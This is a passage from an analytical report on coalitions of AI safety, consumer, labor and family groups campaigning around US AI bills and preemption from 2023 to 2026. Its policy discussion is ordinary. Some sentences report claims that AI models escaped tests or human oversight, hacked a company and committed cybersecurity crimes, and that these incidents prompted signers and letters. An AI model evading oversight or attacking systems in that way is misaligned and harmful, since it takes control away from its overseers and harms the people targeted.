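CAIS sought signatures from the general public. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks people to support "a global slowdown through international agreements", and CAIS plans to deliver the signers' names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Its leading supporters are online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total. One signed because AI models had escaped a test and hacked a company, another to protect the environment and a third to fight misinformation. They made the same demand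 for different reasons, as the clean food campaigners of the 19th century did.

### How much content broad support can bear

The disarmament campaigns kept their demands short to attract more members. If joint statements work the same way, more specific ones should attract a narrower group of signers, but the evidence only partly supports this.

| Statement | Demand | What it leaves open | Range of signatories |
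|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | How to verify the pause | Mostly technologists and academics |
| CAIS sentence, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Everything else | Researchers and the heads of three rival labs |
| Red lines, September 2025 | International agreement by the end of 2026 | Which lines | Scientists, former leaders, lab employees, 70+ organizations |
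| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition with two conditions for lifting it | Who judges the conditions | Political left and right, scientists, celebrities |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles | How to put many of them into law | Unions, churches, left and right, 313 organizations |
| Moratorium call, September 2026 | Global halt with five conditions | Exactly which models count | Rights, labor and justice groups |

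The clearest comparison is between the two texts of 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the first, a letter that would have stopped their work. Two months later they signed the second, a single sentence that required no action from them. Opinions about AI were changing quickly that spring, but two months of new information can hardly explain the whole difference.

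The declaration looks like an exception, since it has the most principles and perhaps the widest range of organizations. Agreement in spirit explains part of this. Many principles are also general enough for opponents to interpret differently. A socialist and a conservative can both want AI's benefits "shared broadly" and still disagree about taxes. But a few principles, such as criminal liability for executives, are quite specific, and they did not drive unions or churches away.

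A better explanation is that a demand mainly puts off the people it would burden. Criminal penalties for AI executives would not burden a church, for example, so FLI could add principles aimed at the industry without losing much support from civil society, and it had not invited the industry. It would have had more trouble with a principle on who should pay displaced workers, or on whether to negotiate with China.

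The signatory counts are harder to compare. The moratorium call may have drawn about 60 signatories because its demands were strict, but FLI has more than 35 staff, spent months recruiting supporters for the declaration, and kept collecting names afterward. A fairer test would be to send a vague version and a specific version of the same text to similar organizations, chosen at random, and compare how many sign each.

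### From signatures to staff

The Pro-Human AI Coalition asks its members for more than a signature. It has more than 50 member organizations on four continents, far fewer than the 313 that endorsed the similarly named declaration. Its chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, and executive director, Lara Galinsky, founded it with Anthony Aguirre of FLI, Frank McCourt of the technology nonprofit Project Liberty and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact.

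The members work together in five workstreams. They coordinate policy efforts at the state, federal and international levels, design AI systems meant to be safe, open and fair, work with countries besides the United States and China, test which messages move people to act, and try to create demand for better AI products.

The coalition has a staff and a steering committee, like the umbrella campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons. But those campaigns each had a single short demand, whereas the coalition has a broad mission and a range of projects. Members can take part in the work that suits them, which should reduce quarrels, but they may find it hard to tell when they have won.

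The steering committee is much less diverse than the group in New Orleans. It consists of FLI, Project Liberty, Ergo Impact, the Canadian research institute Mila and the philanthropic Omidyar Network. No union, church or partisan group has a seat, so the people who direct the work have more similar backgrounds than those who signed the declaration. Omidyar also gives grants to other nonprofits, so any coalition member that hopes for one has a reason to stay on good terms with the committee, even if it disagrees with the coalition's plans.

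## Coalitions formed around AI bills in the United States

Organizations can sign a declaration together if they agree with its spirit, but to campaign for a bill together they have to agree on definitions, penalties and exemptions, because courts enforce the exact words of a law. They also have to compromise, since one partner may accept lower fines to keep an audit requirement while another would rather keep the fines. When legislators demand changes in the last days of a session, the partners must decide quickly whether the amended bill is still worth supporting. If they can't agree, one may oppose a bill that another is still promoting.

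Blocking a bill takes much less agreement than passing one, since partners only have to prefer existing law to the proposal. American AI safety organizations have joined coalitions to pass bills and coalitions to block them, often with the same partners.

### California's SB 1047

In California, outside organizations can be a bill's official sponsors, helping to write it and campaign for it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of CAIS, specialized in severe risks from AI. Encode Justice, a youth organization now called Encode AI, mobilized students. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, was a natural advocate for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill proposed for researchers and small companies. CalCompute would have done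 little to prevent a catastrophe, but it gave groups worried about corporate power their own reason to support the bill.

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

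In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments to reduce opposition to the bill. The amendments removed a proposed new state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and afterwards wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The other large developers did not change their position.

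The state senate had already passed a stricter version by 32 votes to 1, so the sponsors needed the concessions mainly to win over Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on September 29, 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act left out

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, favored transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, a newer nonprofit, replaced the CAIS Action Fund as the third sponsor. Some of the earlier experience carried over through people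 such as Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 at the Action Fund and was at Encode by the time of SB 53.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. It contains no shutdown requirement and no general duty to prevent catastrophes. Wiener also removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final votes. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto.

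The new law was easier to pass partly because it required less. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that a company can comply by publishing a document that covers the required topics in little detail. Bullock gives the cursory framework of Musk's company xAI as an example.

In New York, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Encode campaigned for it, and the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project worked with ParentsTogether to organize a letter in which more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged. Hochul instead negotiated a version much closer to California's SB 53 and signed the act in December 2025. Bores and Gounardes gave up a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they gained an office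 in the state's financial regulator with some power to write rules.

| Bill | Outside groups that did the most work | Provisions dropped along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | New state agency, perjury charges, some lawsuits before harm occurs | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Encode AI, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project | SB 1047's duty of care and shutdown requirement, then outside audits | Law, September 2025 |
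| RAISE Act (New York) | Encode AI, Tech Oversight Project, ParentsTogether | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models; highest fine cut from $30 million to $3 million | Law, December 2025 |

A provision that fails in one state can succeed in another. In 2026 Illinois passed the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to the Office of Senator Wiener. The law's author, Mary Edly-Allen, later joined Wiener, Bores and Gounardes in a letter of September 3 calling on the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint safety agreement that outsiders could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026).

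This means AI safety groups give up less when they compromise, because they can accept a weak bill in one state and ask for more in the next. They lose that option if Congress stops the states from legislating.

### One threat to many state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to a large budget bill. The ban would have preempted, or overridden, laws on largely unrelated subjects, including deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots for children, and put almost nothing in their place.

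Each of these laws had its own defenders, and all of them had reason to oppose the ban. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized a letter from more than 140 organizations of tech workers, teachers, artists and others, described in its *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. A separate petition to the Senate gathered more than 60,000 signatures. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) lists the petition's coordinators, including Common Sense Media, which works on children's safety; Consumer Reports; Public Citizen; and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that lobbies for AI safeguards.

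State officials had influence over Republican senators that the advocacy groups lacked. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. The governors could object on grounds of states' rights without taking a position on AI. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The vote fits Van Dyke's finding that threats to many constituencies at once bring different movements together. But it is weak evidence of what the organizations achieved, because many senators may have been following Senator Marsha Blackburn and their own governors. Blackburn had nearly settled for a five-year ban with exemptions for laws on child safety and musicians' voices, but she withdrew from that deal the night before the vote.

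Supporters of preemption tried again that November, through the annual defense bill. The Office of Senator Markey (2025) urged Democrats to vote against the whole bill if it contained the ban, and other members of Congress stated their opposition in a letter from the Office of Representative Matsui (2025). Demand Progress convened an even larger group of organizations, and its *250+ Orgs to Congress* lists the technology nonprofit Mozilla, SAG-AFTRA and the Children's Advocacy Institute among the signatories. Congress left the ban out of the bill. State AI laws remained under threat, however, because President Trump signed an executive order in December that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

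The groups also learned to apply pressure outside Congress's timetable. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations, including AI safety and disability rights groups, asked several House Democrats to disavow an endorsement from a political committee that favored preemption. The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) names Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia as one of those Democrats. Less than two months later, Subramanyam helped release a draft bill that included preemption.

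### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. For the first time, a draft offered AI safety groups something in exchange for limits on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes oversight, and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

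The federal rules went beyond what any state could easily offer. Trahan's office said in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would make the leading state laws on transparency and auditing national standards. Bullock argues that the Commerce Department could do more with these standards than a state could. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. The draft would have let a federal agency license auditors, revoke their licenses and write rules on conflicts of interest.

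Most AI safety groups that commented did not accept the deal, though they should have if they cared only about catastrophic risks and the laws already in force. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control, but said the draft did not justify preempting the states. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that Steinhauser also defended the draft's independent auditors, which industry lobbyists disliked.

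Bullock, who wants strong rules on catastrophic risk, rejects the trade because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws and will probably pass stronger ones as the risks become more obvious. Preemption would block those laws while the federal rules stayed as they were in 2026. The draft would also have overridden laws that mattered to other groups. Bullock thinks courts would almost certainly have applied it to a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might have applied it to state laws on chatbots for children.

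The second reason helps explain the reaction of the safety groups' partners, who stood to lose more and gain less from the draft. Demand Progress assembled more than 130 organizations against it, including the service workers' union SEIU, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America. A copy of the letter from Check My Ads also lists the Communications Workers of America and Common Sense Media. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave the draft a "hard no". In July, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) asked House Democrats working on AI to exclude any preemption language and require tests for bias. A safety group that accepted the draft would have gained federal rules on its own subject by giving up laws that its partners supported.

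Among supporters of the draft bill, Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, came closest to representing a safety organization. She had developed the idea of licensed private verifiers with colleagues at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), she urged Congress to take up the bill. Unlike most groups, Fathom would see its central proposal become law if the bill passed.

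### The revised bill

Bullock also predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would probably support the bill or stay neutral if the sponsors could show that preemption applied only to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Seven weeks after the draft, the sponsors came close to testing this by introducing the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the act would set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, while leaving states their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

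Several groups changed their positions, though not all of them.

| Organization or expert | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public Knowledge, a consumer group | Opposed | Backed |
| Charlie Bullock, Institute for Law & AI | Best federal framework so far, but harmful as written | Best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction, with flaws |
| Encode AI | Rated it below the July bill | A step in the right direction, with important issues left |
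| Fathom | Hadfield, a collaborator, supported it | Welcomed |
| ARI | Opposed the preemption | Improved, but the preemption needed critical changes |

Most of the praise comes from a press release by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, which left out critics. Even so, several of the people it quotes asked for further changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Fathom wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

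Public Knowledge is the clearest case of a group that dropped its opposition in exchange for a change in the bill's text. It had objected in June that the preemption clause was too broad. Trahan's office reports in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* that the narrower clause resolved the group's central concern.

ARI's reply shows why narrowing the clause satisfied some groups more than others. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that preemption would begin at once, although the new market for auditors would take years to develop. Preemption would also never expire, whereas in the June version it would have ended after three years. The sponsors had protected most state laws on children, consumers and privacy, but they still wanted to override the laws AI safety groups had worked for. Those groups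 now had to decide whether to give up state action on catastrophic risk permanently in exchange for a better federal law.

### Twenty organizations write to the Senate

Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile discussing a stronger offer in the Senate, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their bill would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text, so outside groups could not tell how broad the preemption would be. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that would handle the bill, raised concerns on September 9.

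On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, which makes three demands:

- The government, not AI companies, must set mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent auditors must evaluate advanced models, and companies must not be able to opt out.
- Federal law must set a minimum, with states free to add stricter rules.

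ARI had already made the case for the first demand in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which argued that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The signatories called the three demands the minimum they expected and left other subjects, such as whistleblowers and chatbots for children, for Congress to consider. This let the child safety groups sign without requiring everyone to agree on a chatbot law.

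Fewer than half of the 20 are AI safety organizations. These include the Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, the CAIS Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the democracy group Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. So did all the sponsors of the two California bills, though Economic Security California Action was represented by its national organization. Bores signed as an individual. Groups that had already written bills together could presumably agree on demands more quickly than groups that had not.

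Public Knowledge also signed the letter, although it backed the FRONTIER Act, which would set a single national standard for catastrophic risk rather than a minimum. The two positions are compatible if the letter was an opening demand and the bill an acceptable compromise. They would conflict if senators offered the FRONTIER Act's terms and asked the signatories for a final answer. Public Knowledge might then accept the terms and ARI reject them, and the letter does not commit them to decide together.

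No union signed, nor did PauseAI, ControlAI or Guardrails Action, which had joined the June letter against the Great American AI Act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organization that favors an international halt, is listed only as the affiliation of Malo Bourgon, one of the five individuals who signed. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo also signed in a personal capacity.

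They may have refused to sign, or ARI may not have asked them, or they may have needed more time for a board to approve the text. If they refused, the letter's contents suggest possible reasons. PauseAI and ControlAI want much more than audits and standards, and may not have wanted to endorse rules that let companies keep building more powerful models. The letter also contains no demand about jobs. Labor's allies do not seem to object to its position on the states, since the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, called federal action necessary in a statement and criticized efforts to prevent state lawmaking. Unions had been willing to help block the June draft, but that required them only to agree that it was bad.

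### A letter to candidates, and the bills in December 2026

By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. With no bill text to influence, some groups turned to the lawmakers who would vote on the next bill.

On October 7, Guardrails Action warned candidates in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) described a similarly named political committee's campaign against candidates of both parties.

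Signing such a letter commits a group to more than signing the September letter to the Senate did. The September signatories made requests without threatening a penalty, so they could stay on good terms with every senator. A group that threatens candidates may lose access to those who win anyway. Public charities such as the Future of Life Institute also have to stay out of election campaigns, so some of the 20 September signatories could not have joined a letter like this one, even if they agreed with it.

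The state laws were still in place in early December 2026, and Congress had passed neither a federal safety law nor a general ban on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, three from each party, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was sent the day it was introduced. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

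The new Congress seems more willing to regulate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects its members to want stricter rules than the White House does, and points out that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Overriding one takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. The safety groups therefore have a strong reason to keep conservative partners such as the Institute for Family Studies, and the White House has a chance to ask for preemption again in exchange for a signature.

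## Which conditions hold among AI safety organizations

If the White House offers new safety rules in exchange for preemption, the groups that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 will have to decide whether to hold out together. Research on other movements suggests they are more likely to do so if they face a common threat, hold compatible beliefs, have enough money and know one another. Some of these conditions are clearly present among AI safety organizations, the groups whose main aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, but others are weaker than the long lists of signatories suggest.

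### Threats that reach many groups

The proposed bans on state AI laws were broad threats of the kind that Van Dyke's campus study linked to cross-movement coalitions. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, calls the alliance against the 2025 ban a "horseshoe coalition" that included Steve Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, as well as Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. When the ban was proposed again that autumn, more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it. That December, President Trump issued an order against state AI laws that also threatened to withhold funds from states. Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order "clarified the ideological alignments" on AI.

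Many of the same groups opposed preemption three times in just over a year, so we can be fairly confident that this threat brings different movements together. But it does so only when the preemption is broad. The narrower FRONTIER Act threatened mainly AI safety groups, and Public Knowledge backed it while Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) did not. Supporters of preemption can therefore divide their opponents by narrowing it.

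The AI incidents of 2026 didn't harm the members of Common Cause or Consumer Reports in particular, but they made the safety groups' warnings more believable to organizations with other concerns. In their letter to the Senate, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published, the signatories cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and the accounts of several whistleblowers. They also mentioned models that had escaped human oversight and even committed cybersecurity crimes. It is hard to tell how much the incidents contributed to the letter, because the Senate was drafting a bill at the same time, which would have given the groups a reason to write anyway.

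Industry election spending threatened legislators more directly than it threatened organizations. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), it started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost a congressional primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

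By the autumn this threat had weakened. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withheld a planned second donation of $25 million from Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. The network still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028, so the threat may return. So far, the threat has done more to attract donors to the safety side than to bring organizations together.

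### An opening that favored one party

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reports that voters' anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress in November 2026. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's AI safety bills, won a seat in the House, so several of the groups that signed the letter will have a former partner in Congress.

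An opening like this gives groups a better chance of passing a law together, but also more to disagree about. The Tech Oversight Project, which signed both the March declaration and the September letter, wants Democrats to make the issue their own. Its paper *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which campaigns ran ads about holding technology companies accountable. It counted only two ads mentioning Big Tech from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. It urged Democrats to reject "light-touch approaches" and Silicon Valley fundraisers, and called the Democrats' expected success "our victory".

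The conservative Institute for Family Studies, which also signed both texts, will find it harder to persuade Republican legislators if they come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause. A movement identified with one party can also lose supporters when that party gains power, as the antiwar movement lost many Democrats. AI safety groups still need Republican votes to override a veto. Leading the Future told Curi that AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition, although the network would benefit if winning votes from both parties weakened the bill.

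AI safety organizations have a political opening, but it is too early to say whether it will help them cooperate. The new Congress has not yet met, and no group has had to choose between a Democratic bill and a bipartisan one.

### Six factions

Gage divides AI politics into six factions, and Justen divides it in a broadly similar way. The table combines their descriptions. Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute and takes part in the politics the guide describes. Justen works at a journalism center that receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety.

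| Faction | Main belief or activity | Part in the 2026 midterms |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI will bring abundance, while regulation protects large companies and helps China | Funded Leading the Future |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading labs need binding rules | Funded Public First, which backed candidates in both parties |
| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI | Campaigned against candidates, nearly all of them Republicans |
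| AI Ethics | AI already does harm, for example through bias and the exploitation of workers | No election spending |
| MAGA Populists | AI endangers jobs, children, families and faith | Turned against data centers; both industry and safety groups courted their candidates |
| Pragmatists | Work on the wording of bills | No election spending |

These factions disagree about what to demand, what the problem is, and whether to work with AI companies. Groups that are close on one of these questions can be far apart on another, so a single measure of the distance between factions would be misleading.

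### Pausing AI or regulating it

The sharpest disagreement over goals is within the safety faction. PauseAI and ControlAI want to stop the development of the most powerful systems, while ARI, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project lobby for audits and safety standards. Justen traces part of this division to two camps that formed before ChatGPT, one around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the other around Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. In 2023, Yudkowsky dismissed a six-month pause as too little and called for a complete shutdown. Both camps expect powerful AI soon and think it could end badly, yet Justen describes "open wounds and persistent online attacks" between them.

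Research on disarmament campaigns suggests that such differences matter most when partners must agree on one demand. The record so far is consistent with this. PauseAI and ControlAI signed the March declaration but not the more specific September letter, although ARI may not have asked them to sign it.

Audits and a pause are compatible if legislators treat audits as a first step, but not if legislators think an audit law has dealt with the problem. A group that wants a pause may therefore support the same bill as ARI one year and oppose it the next, depending on what it expects Congress to do afterwards. This disagreement probably wouldn't prevent joint statements or marches, but it is a serious obstacle to a shared campaign for a bill.

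### Extinction, present harms and corporate power

In 2023 the most serious disagreement seemed to be over diagnosis. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe how the pause letter drew attention to tensions between the overlapping AI ethics and AI safety communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* sets out each side's main complaint. Ethics researchers argue that work on unlikely catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from people AI already harms. Engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are often too general to guide model design.

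Both complaints are about priorities, and groups that disagree about priorities can still support the same law for different reasons, as the clean food campaigners did. The September letter describes advanced AI as posing "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies signed it, although none was founded to prevent human extinction.

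According to Justen, many safety groups now worry about job loss and concentrated power as well as extinction, and share the complaint that companies are gaining enormous power without taking responsibility for the harm they do. Conservatives make a similar complaint. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes their concern about "a tiny and unaccountable elite" and about families, children and local communities. Their proposals include limits on data centers and on minors' access to chatbots, but are vaguer about labor. Most of these groups can therefore agree that corporate power is a problem, but they are more likely to divide over what the government owes workers.

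Some organizations' diagnoses of AI's dangers still lead them to support conflicting policies. Fight for the Future's *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) opposes policies that would undermine open-source models. A safety group that fears what anyone could do with a freely available model may support such policies.

Researchers in the two fields also mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap* examined 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83 percent of co-authorship ties were within one field. Fewer than one paper in ten used keywords from both. But 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used both sets of keywords, so many researchers are at least familiar with the other field's subjects. Campaign groups may find it easier to cooperate than researchers, since they can sign a letter without agreeing on a method.

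There is fairly strong evidence that disagreement over diagnosis no longer keeps safety, consumer and family groups apart, because they have signed on to specific demands. The evidence is much weaker for the ethics organizations, since the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute signed neither the declaration nor the letter as organizations.

### Whether to work with Anthropic

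Justen calls the AI company Anthropic a "flashpoint" within AI safety. Critics, especially those close to Yudkowsky, consider it hypocritical for building what it warns is dangerous. Defenders, many of them close to Coefficient Giving, argue that a cautious company among the leaders can do safety research that requires the most advanced models, set standards that put pressure on its competitors, and warn governments when something goes wrong.

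The defenders also have ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and joined the company in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic, although he reportedly moved a stake worth more than $500 million into a separate nonprofit vehicle. These ties give critics a reason to doubt the defenders' independence, though they don't show that the defenders are wrong.

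The same disagreement affects how observers classify money. Gage treats Anthropic's political donations as AI safety money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts them, along with OpenAI's, as part of an industry effort to buy influence. Public Citizen signed the September letter with ARI, yet it calls super PACs "corporate supremacist" when they spend industry fortunes to reward allies and punish opponents. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also speaks for Public First, the network that Anthropic supports. His two roles could become awkward if the partners disagreed about a bill that Anthropic supported, though those roles don't show that Anthropic influenced the letter.

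This dispute may threaten cooperation more than the one over diagnosis, because it concerns who belongs. Feminists for Life lost its partners when support for abortion rights became a test of who counted as a feminist. Refusing money or help from AI companies could become a similar test for AI groups. It hasn't so far. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept the industry out of its New Orleans meeting but still signed the same letter as ARI. But the signatories have not yet had to take a common position on Anthropic, so the letter is weak evidence that they could.

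### Who pays for AI safety

According to Justen, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $530 million to work on risks from advanced AI since it made the subject an official focus in 2016. Most of its money comes from Moskovitz, so one donor has had an unusual influence on the field. Determining how much each group depends on Coefficient Giving would require a breakdown of the group's income.

By Zald and McCarthy's reasoning, a large funder could encourage cooperation by funding a coalition, and later encourage conflict by making similar groups compete for a grant. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has funders on its steering committee, is the closest example of the cooperative case. ARI is a member but did not sign the March declaration as an organization.

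AI safety organizations probably compete for grants most strongly with each other, because unions are funded by dues and consumer groups have their own donors. If Van Dyke's campus findings apply here, more money for AI safety might help ARI cooperate with Encode AI without making either more likely to cooperate with a union.

Donations increased as the threat from industry money became visible. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates after seeing how much Leading the Future was raising. He didn't want politicians to keep quiet about AI for fear of a rich opponent. Other donors gave similar reasons. In Staggenborg's explanation, a threat brings in donations, and the donations ease rivalry. Here the threat brought in donations, but they did not obviously ease rivalry, because they went to several political committees with different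 strategies.

### What the election money did

Published totals for AI election spending look inconsistent because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, to political groups with industry ties | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
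| $72.3 million | Reported spending by AI super PACs up to November 6: $27.9 million by the Tech Right, $44.4 million by AI Safety and AI Populist groups | Gage |
| $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors up to mid-October | Curi |

By Gage's figures, the safety and populist groups accounted for about 61 percent of the super PAC spending. They had substantial funds, but these came partly from the industry they wanted to regulate. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Sledge reports that the company barred its donations from being spent on elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First's network $1 million. Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million, and its backers include AI industry employees and the American Federation of Teachers, which had signed the March declaration.

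Sledge counts $50.7 million in primary spending by Public First and Leading the Future, including $21.3 million on the contest over Bores. In the general election, Public First backed both Democrats and Republicans because it wants both parties to adopt the issue. Its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost. The AI Populists instead tried to make AI industry money a liability for the candidates it helped. Gage counts 11 wins in 11 attempts for Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted, so the 11 wins involved ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Gage points out that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, which makes it hard to tell what the money achieved.

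The two strategies sometimes conflicted. Public First supported Republican Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won. Tech Oversight's report presents an advertisement attacking Ricketts over tax breaks for Meta as an example of a message that could win elections. Guardrails Alliance angered some Democrats by opposing Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. They argued that its strategy could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

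Plentiful money has allowed the factions to act separately. A group that can't afford a campaign alone has to find partners and compromise with them, but a group with $10 million can hire its own staff and choose its own targets. We can be confident that the safety side as a whole has enough money for joint work, but there is little evidence that the money has made it more cooperative.

### The organizations on both lists

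*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March, and the September letter are the two broadest recent texts whose organizational signatories we can compare. Ten of the 20 organizations that signed the letter are also listed on the declaration's website, counting two that signed the declaration through a sister organization.

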